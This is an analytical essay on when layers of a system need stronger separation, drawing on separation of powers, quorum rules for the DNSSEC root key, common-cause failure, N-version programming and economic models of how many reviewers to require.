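# How strongly to separate the layers of a system: severity of failure, concentration of control and reversibility

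## What it means to separate layers, and the claim that the strength should vary

Separating the layers of a system means dividing its work so that different people, bodies or components set the rules, make the decisions, carry them out and review them. Organisations vary greatly in how far they do this. A shop clerk can refund ten dollars to a customer without asking anyone, while a bank sending several million dollars abroad will usually have one officer enter the payment and another release it. A clerk's mistake would lose the shop ten dollars, but an error or theft by a lone bank officer could bankrupt a small bank, and the money may be impossible to recover once the recipient has moved it on.

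Governments, power plants and the companies that build AI systems face similar choices with more at stake. A natural generalisation from the bank example is that separation should be stronger where failure does more harm, where fewer people hold control and where a decision is harder to undo. The terms of that claim need to be defined before anyone can judge it.

### Layers and the people who hold them

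A layer is a part of a system with its own function: setting rules, deciding, executing or reviewing. The function defines the layer, regardless of who or what performs it, and one person can hold several layers. A shop clerk who decides on a refund and opens the till to pay it holds two, while the owner who set the refund rule holds another. If nobody later compares the till with the receipts, the review layer is missing. Layers are separate when different people, bodies or components hold them and none can do the others' work. That last condition is easy to lose. If two bank officers with separate job titles know each other's passwords, either of them can send money alone.

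Constitutional writers have faced similar confusion over the word "power". The political scientist M.J.C. Vile (1998), in *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, counts at least five senses of it: an ability to get one's way, a legal authority, a function, an agency, and the people who staff the agency. He therefore treats agencies, functions and persons as things a constitution can separate independently. A country might have a separate legislature and executive with separate functions, but staff both with the same people. Vile also distinguishes functions from tasks. Building roads and keeping the peace are tasks, and giving them to different ministries does not separate layers, because each ministry might still write its own rules, apply them and judge the complaints.

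### Divided steps and two keys

Separation of duties is the rule that no person or component may complete a sensitive task alone. In *Patterns of Integrity*, Nick Szabo applies it to functions that are too valuable to give up but require a power someone could abuse. The designer divides such a function into steps, each necessary for the function to work or for the abuse of its power, and assigns each step to a different person or organisation. These parties then monitor and constrain one another. Szabo also calls this "required conspiracy", because at least two parties must collude to abuse the power.

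One of his examples is a company that sells goods. Different parties run the warehouse, make the sales and receive the payments, and all of them report every transaction to accounting. If goods go out and somebody pockets the payment, accounting will find a delivery with no matching receipt. To hide the theft, the thief would have to get the other parties to falsify their records in a consistent way.

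Computer security has a similar principle, called separation of privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The principle is that, where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is better than one that opens with a single key. Different programs, organisations or individuals can then hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information. The paper's examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the defence system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people both give the correct command.

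Requiring two keys differs slightly from dividing the steps. In the trading company, the warehouse and the accountants do different jobs. Two key-holders may do the same job, in which case the second key adds another person's consent but not another function. The bank transfer could be either. The second officer adds a review layer if they compare the payment with the customer's order, but is only a second person executing the transfer if they just press the button when asked.

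Programmers also use the reversed phrase, privilege separation, with a different meaning. In MIT's lecture notes *Privilege separation*, it means breaking a program into components and giving each one only the privileges it needs, so that an attacker who takes over one component can do limited damage. The idea does not require one component to consent to what another does.

### Dividing functions and dispersing power

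Separation of powers is the division of a state's law-making, executive and judicial functions among distinct institutions. Checks and balances are powers that let one institution block or review what another does. In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013) distinguishes both from the principle that nobody should hold too much power. Writers often run the three together, but each has a different rationale. If the aim is only to disperse power, it doesn't matter which powers are dispersed. An agency that partly makes rules and partly judges cases is as good a place to put some power as a court, and works just as well as a check. Whether a body is legislating or judging matters only if the aim is to separate functions.

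Waldron cares about separation partly because he thinks legislation, adjudication and administration each have an integrity worth protecting, but mainly because he values what he calls articulated governance. Before officials act against a particular person, a legislature should have laid down a general rule for everyone, and a court should have found that this person's conduct falls under it. He thinks officials exercise power more respectfully this way than by making one undifferentiated decision to do something about somebody.

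What Vile calls the "pure doctrine" of the separation of powers shows the weakness of dividing functions without adding checks. Under this doctrine, each branch keeps to its own function and no individual sits in more than one branch. The branches do not actively control one another, because their separate existence is supposed to be enough to restrain them. But the doctrine has no remedy for a branch that starts doing another's work. Constitution-makers therefore added positive checks, such as an executive veto over legislation and a legislative power of impeachment. Each check gives one branch a limited part in another's function, which is, strictly speaking, a small breach of the separation the check protects.

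Dividing functions and dispersing power both affect how strong a separation is. The first determines where the system is divided, and the second determines how many parties an abuser has to win over. Designers can raise that number without adding a function, for example by requiring a third signature at a bank. Waldron's example is a legislature split into two chambers, which someone worried about concentrated power might want but which separating functions does not by itself provide.

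### The claim, stated exactly

The strength of separation between layers is how hard it is for a single party, fault or shared pressure to defeat several of them at once.

> Other things equal, a system's layers need stronger separation when the failure of a layer or decision would do more severe harm, when control is more concentrated, and when the decision is harder to reverse.

Concentration of control is how far a few parties can bring about an outcome without others' cooperation. Reversibility is how fully, cheaply and quickly someone can undo a decision, and who can do so. The claim is that S = f(C, K, I), where S is the required strength of separation, C is consequence (the severity of the harm), K is concentration and I is irreversibility, and that f increases when any one of the three increases and the other two stay fixed.

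That leaves the shape of f open. The claim is enough to rank two cases only when one is at least as high as the other on every factor. The bank transfer needs more separation than the refund because it does more harm if it goes wrong and is harder to undo, and a single officer acting alone would have as much control over it as the clerk has over the till. But the claim is not enough to rank the deletion of the only copy of one family's photographs against an afternoon's outage of a website that a million people use. The outage does more harm in total, but it is over by evening, while the deletion is permanent. Ranking them requires an exchange rate between harm and permanence, which the claim does not include and which needs a separate argument.

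The claim also does not imply that more separation is always better. The required strength can rise and still be close to zero, as when a refund goes from ten dollars to eleven. Every added approver takes time and may refuse a good action. The words "other things equal" cover these drawbacks, as well as how often failures happen and how trustworthy the people involved are. An ambulance crew and a demolition crew both make irreversible decisions with lives at stake, but they should not have the same approval procedure, because the demolition can wait until tomorrow.

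The advice to separate layers more strongly where control is concentrated would be circular if "concentration of control" meant only a lack of separation. It would then recommend separating layers wherever nobody has done so yet. Concentration therefore has to be measured outside the system, by how many rival firms, courts, voters or suppliers could refuse to go along or could repair the result. If outsiders can do so, a weak division inside the system may be tolerable, but if they can't, that division is the only check left.

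Severity and irreversibility also overlap, because a harm is larger the longer it lasts. One way to avoid counting duration twice is to define severity as the total harm if nobody responds to the failure, and irreversibility as the share of that harm that nobody could prevent or repair after the failure.

### Where the claim comes from

Each factor has its own tradition. On consequence, Szabo comes close to claiming that more severe failures call for stronger separation. He says that dividing the steps makes the work more correct but less efficient, timely and reliable, where reliability means the odds that the job gets done at all. He thinks his pattern is most useful where abuse does substantially more harm than an occasional failure to perform the function. He offers this condition for when to use separation but no scale for how much to use. Because the condition compares two harms, higher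 stakes do not by themselves justify more separation if inaction grows more harmful as fast as abuse does. The consequence part of the claim therefore depends heavily on "other things equal".

Constitutional writers, including Montesquieu and Madison, have long worried about concentration of control. Waldron lists several possible reasons for dispersing power, the simplest being that it reduces the damage any fallible or corrupt official can do. By that reasoning, concentration matters because it makes failures more severe. He also suggests that citizens may want several places to appeal to when one part of government fails them, which is not only a matter of how much damage the failure does.

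The nearest tradition on reversibility is the legal study of entrenchment, the practice of making rules hard to change. In *Constitutional Handcuffs*, Albert (2017) describes entrenchment as a matter of degree, from provisional to permanent, and notes that a legislature can entrench even an ordinary law by requiring a special majority to alter it. Entrenchment counts both for and against the claim, because it separates the people who act today from the rules they act under but also makes the choice of those rules harder to reverse.

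Being able to reverse a decision helps little if nobody learns in time that it needs reversing. Saltzer and Schroeder report a related suggestion, that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace elaborate prevention. For example, commanders who know that a tactical plan has leaked may be able to draw up a different one, making the leaked plan worthless. They add that computer systems rarely use this approach, because a clever attacker can also erase the traces.

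No known text states all three factors as a single rule, though one may well exist, since the relevant writing is scattered across law, accounting, engineering and computer security. For now the combined claim is a synthesis and needs its own arguments, because a source that supports one factor doesn't necessarily support the other two.

Elias Kunnas makes a broader claim about layers in *The Three-Layer Architecture*, a personal essay and not established science. He argues that complex systems able to rewrite their own rules need three layers to last: a reactive layer that acts in real time, a strategic layer that steers over a longer horizon, and a constitutional layer that holds the rules. The rules can change only through a special, guarded channel, never through the ordinary work of the other layers. He sees this pattern in cells, where the nuclear envelope keeps DNA apart from the cytoplasm,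 in operating systems with a privileged kernel, and in constitutions that require supermajorities for amendment. He also expects AI systems to drift if their safety rules and ordinary beliefs change through the same channel.

The computing case is solid. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a processor in which a special register fixes the part of memory that a program can reach. A program can change the register only while a "privileged" bit is on, and a user program can turn that bit on only by handing control to the supervisor program in the same instruction. (Kunnas cites their paper for privilege separation, but this mechanism fits his meaning better than their two-key principle does.)

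The rest of Kunnas's argument is looser. He calls the historical mapping "interpretive, not formal" and grades his general derivation below the observation about cells. He defines layers by function and lets the same organ play different layers at different moments, so his terms could probably describe almost any long-lived system. Even if he is right that durable systems protect their rules, this shows only that protection exists, which lends little support to the claim that it should be stronger in some cases than in others.

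It is unclear whether anyone can tell a strong separation from one that exists only on paper, or tell when adding an approver does more harm than the failures that approver would prevent. It is also unclear whether concentration and irreversibility matter on their own or only because they make the harm worse. Some grave and irreversible decisions are also dangerous to delay, and it is unclear whether people can use the claim to make them.

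## What makes a separation strong or weak

Two firms can both require a second signature on large payments, yet the rule can be much harder to defeat at one than at the other. At one firm, the second signer is the first signer's assistant, who signs a pile of forms every Friday without reading them. At the other, the second signer is an officer at a different company who checks each payment against the invoice. The second arrangement is stronger in several ways, and each can vary without the others.

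### How separations differ

A checker shares fewer superiors and interests with the person being checked if they work in another department, and fewer still if they work for another organisation. For example, another doctor on the ward, the hospital's pharmacist or an independent pharmacist could check a doctor's prescription. The other doctor may catch a writing error, but works the same long shifts and may owe the prescriber a favour. The hospital pharmacist has a different job and manager, but both managers answer to the same director. The independent pharmacist also has a different employer.

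Separations also differ in what the second party can do. A decision-maker can ignore an adviser. An auditor who reads the books afterwards can expose a bad decision but not prevent it, which is good enough only if someone can still undo it. Someone with a veto can prevent it, but the action goes ahead if they aren't paying attention. Requiring the second party to use a key is stronger still, because the action can't go ahead until they do.

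The strength of a separation also depends on how many people must agree and on who appoints, pays and dismisses them, since whoever does so has some influence over their decisions. A city might employ its own building inspectors or let developers choose and pay private ones. Both kinds may have the same legal power to halt construction, but a developer who dislikes a private inspector's findings can hire a more lenient one next time.

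Finally, something has to stop people from bypassing the second party. A firm's handbook might forbid anyone to approve their own payments, but people can ignore the handbook. Payment software could refuse a second approval from the same account, but an administrator could create another account. The firm can prevent that by moving approvals to a separate machine with its own administrator. It could also keep the approving device in a safe, disconnected from any network, so that a thief would have to come in person and open the safe.

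These features can't be added up into a single score, because the strength of a separation depends on the easiest way to defeat the layers together. Improving a feature that is already strong may therefore achieve nothing. For example, using a separate machine doesn't help if one boss can pressure both approvers, and a reviewer whom nobody can dismiss may still be using the same faulty software as everyone else.

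### A quorum rule worked through: the internet's root key

A k-of-n quorum rule requires at least k of n authorised parties to agree before an action goes ahead. One of the best-documented quorum rules protects the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds cryptographic signatures that let a computer check that nobody altered the answer on its way. The chain of signatures starts at the root zone, the directory of top-level domains such as .org. Anyone able to misuse the root's master key, called the key signing key, could start a false chain that most checking software would accept.

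Two organisations divide the signing of the root zone. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, performs the internet registry functions known as IANA. It holds the master key and uses it to approve a second key, which the company Verisign holds and uses to sign the zone. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone with a role in controlling one key from having a role in controlling the other, and bars auditors from taking part in controlling either. Planners had also considered dividing the master key itself between organisations. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from a 2008 US government consultation, showed several root key operators, each with a share of the key.

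PTI instead keeps the whole key at two secure sites, in Virginia and California, and brings in outsiders to activate it. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven "cryptographic officers" for each site, seven holders of recovery shares and twelve backup representatives. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven officers to activate the device that contains the key. Rebuilding the separate key that protects the backup copies takes five of the seven recovery shares. Neither the officers nor the holders of recovery shares may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. The higher threshold for recovery makes sense because recovery is rare and can usually wait longer than routine signing.

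A ceremony requires seven people in four roles. Three officers must consent, a ceremony administrator and an internal witness must open the safe room together, and two safe controllers must open the safes. If 5 per cent of trusted people are dishonest, IANA estimates the chance of finding a group willing to collude at less than one in a million.

If each of seven officers has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 0.38 per cent, or 1 in 266. The administrator and the witness each have a 5 per cent chance too. Each of the two controller positions has two holders, either of whom is enough, so the chance of finding a dishonest one is 9.75 per cent per position. The chance of all these failures together is the product, about 1 in 11 million. But if one employer could pressure the administrator, the witness and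 both controllers at once, those four would add almost no protection, and the chance would return to about 1 in 266.

Raising k makes misuse harder but also increases the chance that too few people turn up. The table uses the same 5 per cent chance of dishonesty and an illustrative 20 per cent chance that any given officer cannot attend.

| Officers who must agree, out of 7 | Chance that enough are dishonest | Chance that too few can attend |
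|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.47% |
| 4 | 0.019% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.00001% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.00000008% | 79% |

The two risks are nearly equal at three officers only because of the assumed 20 per cent. Equal risks wouldn't by themselves make three the right number, since a forged root signature and a postponed ceremony do different amounts of harm. Adding officers while keeping k at three would make postponement less likely but forgery more likely, because a quorum would be easier to gather for either purpose.

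A high k makes it more likely that lost shares will leave a key unusable. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, describes how this happened in 2025 to the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers. The society had split the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three shares, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his share, and nobody could count the votes. The society decided to hold the election again with a threshold of two out of three. If each trustee has a 1 per cent chance of losing a share, that change cuts the chance of an uncountable election from about 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent, but it also allows two trustees to collude.

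### When everyone is absent for the same reason

The table applies only if the officers' absences are unrelated. In early 2020 the pandemic gave them a common cause by closing borders, because ICANN had chosen officers from around the world to make collusion harder. According to ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), only three of the seven officers for the Virginia site lived in the United States, and only two of those could attend the ceremony scheduled for April. Without new signatures, DNSSEC checks would have begun to fail in July, causing widespread outages.

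ICANN's board approved four options, in order of preference: a normal ceremony, one with only US-based participants, one with a minimal staff in the Los Angeles area, and, as a last resort, suspending the signing of the root. The actual ceremony was close to the third option. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes how the officers gave different members of ICANN's staff the items that officers normally bring themselves. Seven people were in the secure facility while the officers followed by video. They generated nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so they didn't need another ceremony that year.

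Different people still held the quorum's credentials, but they now all worked for one organisation. ICANN made up for part of the loss with a public livestream and an outside auditor, so for one ceremony it relied more on observation and less on outsiders holding necessary keys. The episode also showed that even in ordinary times the officers can't physically prevent an unauthorised signing, though they can make one very conspicuous. ICANN had designed its facilities so that staff could hold a ceremony alone in a disaster, and its planners were prepared to drill open an officer's deposit box if a key couldn't reach them.

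### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause, such as a closed border, a power cut or a manager who pressures everyone, disables several safeguards at once. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. In this model, a fraction of each safeguard's failures, called beta (β), comes from causes that disable all the safeguards together, and the remaining failures are independent.

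Suppose each of two safeguards fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 time in 10,000. If instead 10 per cent of failures have a shared cause, the probability that both fail is

> βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108

where p is the probability that one safeguard fails. That is about 1 in 925, more than ten times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

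In this model, a third safeguard of the same kind also adds little. It would make total failure a hundred times less likely if the safeguards were independent, but with a beta of 10 per cent it lowers the probability of total failure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Keeping two safeguards and reducing beta to 1 per cent lowers it to about 0.0002. A designer with money for one improvement should usually spend it on making the existing safeguards less alike, which is why some safety standards grade the independence of reviewers as well as their number.

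The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every safeguard, when many shared causes defeat only some. Beta is also hard to estimate. Engineers can draw on records of failed pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for groups of human reviewers, so a precise beta for them would be a guess.

### Does separate authorship give independent errors?

One way to reduce shared faults is to have different people build each safeguard without consulting one another. In N-version programming, several teams independently write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. If the teams make different mistakes, two correct programs can outvote a faulty one.

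In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

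Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Shared failures were far more common than independence would predict, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independent failure at the 99 per cent confidence level.

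People's errors can coincide even if they don't copy one another or make the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would both fail on 1 input in a million. Instead, they both fail on 1 in 10,000, because both have trouble with the same inputs. The same may be true of human reviewers if the cases that confuse one also tend to confuse the others.

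Supporters of N-version programming, notably the group around Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the experiment used students and lacked the strict development rules that keep versions diverse. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misstating what they had done, and described the experiment as a test of one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. The reply is fair within that limited scope. One small program can't show how often separately written software fails together, but it is enough to show that nobody should assume independence.

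Extra versions can still help despite this result. The software engineer Les Hatton later argued that three voting versions would probably be more reliable than a single good one, because correlated failures reduce the benefit of voting but don't remove it. However, that benefit may not keep growing as the individual programs improve.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions of a program fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. At one failure per billion hours, a tester would have to run a single system for about 114,000 years to expect to see one failure. Cost used to be another obstacle to N-version programming, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions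 much cheaper and that people have begun to experiment with them. These versions are worth less if the models that write them tend to make similar mistakes.

### Sagan's argument that more safeguards can mean less safety

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear organisations, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could even make the sites less secure. An added safeguard does harm only if it creates new dangers or makes the existing safeguards worse. Common-cause failure alone does neither, because a safeguard that always fails alongside another is useless but not harmful. Sagan describes three ways that adding safeguards can do harm.

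First, layers can share faults, and additions can bring new ones. Every new component can fail, and its failure may damage the rest. Guards can themselves be a threat, since they have weapons and access. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a willing accomplice to theft, and one accomplice is enough, a force of 10 has about a 1 per cent chance of including one and a force of 100 has nearly a 10 per cent chance. In quorum terms, n (the number of guards) rises while k (the number of accomplices needed) stays at one. Requiring several guards to act together before anyone can reach the material would raise k and reduce the risk.

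Shirking can also weaken a separation, because people who know that someone else is checking may check less carefully. Suppose a lone inspector misses 10 per cent of defects. Two equally careful inspectors whose errors are independent would together miss only 1 per cent. If each relaxes and misses 40 per cent, together they miss 16 per cent, which is worse than the lone inspector. The second inspector does net harm only if each one's miss rate rises above about 32 per cent, more than triple the original rate.

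The remaining premise is overcompensation, meaning that people who feel safer take more risks. The space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber rings at each joint, and NASA managers kept flying after finding damage to the first ring, partly because they trusted the second as a backup. On the morning of *Challenger*'s last launch in January 1986, cold weather weakened both rings at once, and neither sealed one of the joints.

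If these effects together outweigh the new safeguard's protection, safety falls. Sagan's argument is valid, but it shows only that this can happen. He does not claim that redundancy usually backfires, and spare engines and backup generators save lives. His evidence also comes largely from cases that went wrong. When a second guard deters a thief, there is usually nothing to investigate, so a collection of accidents will tend to make redundancy look worse than it is.

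Designers can also respond to each mechanism. They can plant errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, and record who missed what, which makes it harder for reviewers to leave the work to a colleague. They can keep the number of operations fixed when they add a safeguard, so that people don't respond to the added safety by taking more risk. And they can give the second party a different job from the first. In Szabo's trading company, the accountants who compare deliveries with payments can't leave the comparison to the warehouse, because the warehouse doesn't make one. Sagan's argument therefore counts more against adding identical checkers than against separation in general.

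### Nominal and effective separation

A separation is nominal if the layers have different names, titles or offices but one party, fault or pressure can easily defeat them together. It is effective if defeating one layer leaves the others working. Most arrangements fall in between, and the same arrangement can be effective against theft but nominal against pressure from a shared boss.

Even the root key has a nominal barrier. Activating the device can require each officer's credential and a PIN, but IANA sets the PIN to 11223344 for every smartcard and publishes it, so it adds almost no protection. This does little harm, because the real protection comes from the officers' physical keys, the safes and the requirement that several people be present. Counting the PIN as another lock would overestimate the system's strength, which an outsider can discover by reading the policy.

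Outsiders can rarely observe reviews directly, but they can learn a lot from a reviewer's record. A committee that has approved 500 requests and refused none may be a rubber stamp, or it may be so respected that nobody sends it a bad request. Requests that people withdrew or changed after the committee questioned them suggest real scrutiny. The time spent on each review also helps, since nobody can read a hundred-page safety case in five minutes. If a regulator can submit a few requests with known faults, the share that the reviewers catch is better evidence than review times or withdrawn and changed requests.

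An outsider should also ask what happened after the last serious refusal. If the manager replaced the reviewer or sent the request to somebody friendlier, the reviewer had little real power to refuse. Appointments matter for the same reason. IANA bars people directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign from becoming its trusted representatives, which is a good sign. But its policy has the key operator's own security team maintain the list of holders, and four of the current holders have served since 2010. Long service gives people experience, but it can also make them less willing to embarrass an organisation they know well. Neither the team's control of the list nor the long service shows that the officers have failed to act independently.

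A reviewer's dependence on others for information is easy to overlook. Even a reviewer with a secure job has to rely on the honesty of the team under review if they see only that team's summary. An outsider assessing the separation should find out whether the reviewer can get the original records, question staff without their manager present and run tests on separate equipment.

A separation's strength may show most clearly when the second party is missing. If work continues at its usual pace while a required approver is on holiday, either someone else has taken over the approver's duties or the approval never mattered. When ICANN's officers could not travel in 2020, the organisation could get around the need for a quorum in the room only slowly and in public, through a board resolution, a revised practice statement and weeks of consultation.

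## How much separation is worth its cost

The right number of approvers depends on whether the harm they prevent outweighs the delays and mistaken refusals they cause. Economists have studied this trade-off for people who want different things and for people who share a goal but make mistakes.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock ask what voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. Under any rule, that person faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses that other people's decisions impose on them. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of worthwhile agreements that people fail to reach.

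External costs are highest when any one member can commit the whole group. The chapter's example is a town that repairs a street whenever a resident asks and pays for the work out of property tax. Each resident gets most of the benefit of repairing their own street but pays only a small share of the cost, so the town repairs too many streets. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must, because anyone who would lose from a decision can veto it.

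Decision costs rise as more people have to agree, and they rise steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. If 60 of 100 people must agree and one of them demands too much, the others can turn to somebody else. If all 100 must agree, each can hold out for the entire gain. Buchanan and Tullock think the cost of bargaining under unanimity could approach infinity in a large group. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they point out that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision costs mattered.

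The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs. Suppose x is the share of the group that must agree, external costs are A(1 − x)² and decision costs are Bx². These curves are only illustrative, but they have the right general shape, and their sum is lowest at

> x = A / (A + B)

If A and B are equal, half the group should have to agree. If A is three times B, the best rule is a 75 per cent majority, and if A is nine times B, it is 90 per cent.

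Different subjects therefore call for different majorities. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that take away their property or other established rights, because they have most to fear from these. In some towns, for example, changing the permitted use of one plot may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. A less demanding rule is enough for fire safety or mosquito control. Buchanan and Tullock give the simple majority no special status and see little reason to prefer 51 per cent to 49.

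A more important subject doesn't always need a larger majority, though. A plan to seize land threatens owners with larger losses, which raises A, but it also gives them more to bargain over, which raises B. If both double, the best majority stays the same. Unanimity protects people only from what the group does. If neighbours can't agree on a rule about factory smoke, the smoke keeps soiling their laundry. The argument also assumes that people don't know whether they will usually win or lose. Buchanan and Tullock accept that it has little relevance to a society in which one group expects to remain dominant.

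### Reviewers who share a goal but make mistakes

Engineers deciding whether a bridge is safe to open mostly want the same thing, but they can misjudge the evidence. They may open an unsafe bridge (a wrongful approval) or keep a safe one closed (a wrongful refusal).

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme ways to combine fallible judgements. A hierarchy accepts a proposal only if everyone approves it, while a polyarchy accepts it if anyone does. If two managers each independently approve half of the proposals they see, a hierarchy accepts 25 in every 100 and a polyarchy accepts 75. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad proposals but rejects more good ones.

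Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, looked for this pattern in 609 mutual funds, which made about 153,000 decisions to buy a stock between late 2004 and early 2007. He judged the stocks that a fund bought, and those it could have bought but didn't, by their returns over the next quarter. Funds in which any manager could buy alone bought about 26 stocks a quarter on average, compared with 16 for funds whose managers had to agree. The funds that let managers buy alone also missed fewer good stocks and bought more bad ones.

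Only 52 funds let any manager buy alone. Funds also changed their structure too rarely for Csaszar to compare the same fund before and after a change, so some other difference between the funds could explain part of the result. His case is stronger because structure made no significant difference to errors in selling, which managers described as a semi-automatic process with little deliberation.

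### When another reviewer is worth adding

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, asked how many reviewers an organisation should have. In a simple version of their model, a share q of proposals are good. Accepting a good proposal gains G and accepting a bad one loses L. Each reviewer approves a good proposal with probability g and a bad one with probability b, independently of the others, and charges c to look at it. If all n reviewers must approve, the average value of a proposal is

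> V(n) = qG·gⁿ − (1 − q)L·bⁿ − cn

Another reviewer is worth adding if

> (1 − q)L·bⁿ(1 − b) > qG·gⁿ(1 − g) + c

The left side is the harm the new reviewer would prevent, and the right side is their fee plus the value of the good proposals they would refuse.

Suppose nine proposals in ten are good and a good one is worth 1. Each reviewer costs 0.01 and approves 95 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones. If a bad proposal does harm of 10, a second reviewer prevents 0.16 of expected harm but loses about 0.05 through the reviewer's fee and rejected good proposals. A third would prevent only 0.03 more and lose about as much as the second, so the best number is two.

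| Harm from a bad proposal (L) | Best number of reviewers | Value per proposal | Good proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 5% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 10% |
| 100 | 4 | 0.68 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.61 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.55 | 30% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 0.49 | 34% |

The best number of reviewers grows roughly with the logarithm of the harm, because each new reviewer cuts the remaining harm to a fifth. If the harm is ten times as large, only one or two more reviewers are needed. With five reviewers, wrongful refusals cost 0.20 per proposal, while the reviewers' fees come to only 0.05.

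In the hierarchy that Sah and Stiglitz analyse, each level sees only what the level below has approved, which makes review slightly cheaper. Their solution for the best number of levels, in the same symbols, is

> n = ln(R · ln b / ln g) / ln(g / b)

where R = (1 − q)(L − c/(1 − b)) / [q(G + c/(1 − g))] is the relative loss from accepting a bad proposal, after allowing for the cost of review. The answer is 2.2 levels at L = 10 and 5.1 at L = 1,000. In a hierarchy of five levels, a bad proposal gets 1.25 reviews on average before someone stops it, but a good one gets about 4.5. A hierarchy therefore saves little when most proposals are good, and it takes longer than a committee whose members all review at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz mention patent races as a case where the delay could cost more than the saving.

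Low stakes can justify making approval easier. At L = 1, letting either of two reviewers approve is worth 0.84, slightly more than relying on one reviewer and clearly more than the 0.79 from requiring both. At high stakes, a quorum can do better than unanimity. At L = 1,000, letting any six of seven reviewers approve is worth 0.75, against 0.61 for the best unanimous panel, because one mistaken refusal no longer blocks a good proposal. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* similarly finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) summarises work by Christensen and Knudsen showing that intermediate structures can achieve combinations of errors that neither extreme can, though they require consulting more people.

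### Where reversibility and concentration enter

Severity and irreversibility both affect L, which should count only harm that nobody can repair. If people could repair 99 per cent of a harm of 1,000, L would be 10 and two reviewers would be enough. Waiting can also help by giving people time to learn more, but the formula ignores this. Concentration of control also matters partly through its effect on L. If outside courts or rival suppliers would stop half of the bad decisions that the reviewers miss, the expected harm halves.

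*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) gives a reason to worry about concentrated control even if the people in control are no worse than anyone else. Sah compares a society's leaders to investment managers who each handle an equal share of a fortune. With one manager instead of many, the average return is the same but the fortune swings more. The swings matter if recovery becomes hard below some level, as when a country loses its credit rating and can no longer borrow cheaply. One bad ruler might push a country below that level, while one bad official among many probably won't. The formula has no term for this because it values each proposal separately.

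### A blind spot that every reviewer shares

The slow growth in the table depends on reviewers making mistakes independently. Suppose that 2 per cent of bad proposals exploit a blind spot that all the reviewers share (a common-cause failure). The chance that a bad proposal gets through is then 0.02 + 0.98bⁿ, which never falls below 0.02 however many reviewers there are.

At L = 1,000, the blind spot alone causes an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.02 = 2 per proposal. Good proposals bring in at most 0.9, so the value is negative with any number of reviewers. Five reviewers still give the smallest loss, about 1.4 per proposal. Refusing every proposal is worth zero, so a ban would be better. With this blind spot, that is true whenever L exceeds about 320.

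Adding a different kind of check can make the activity worthwhile. Suppose a test on separate equipment costs 0.05, five times as much as a reviewer. It passes 95 per cent of good proposals but only 10 per cent of bad ones, including those in the blind spot. Four reviewers plus this test are worth about 0.39 per proposal. The numbers are invented, but the test would be worth adding even if it cost several times as much.

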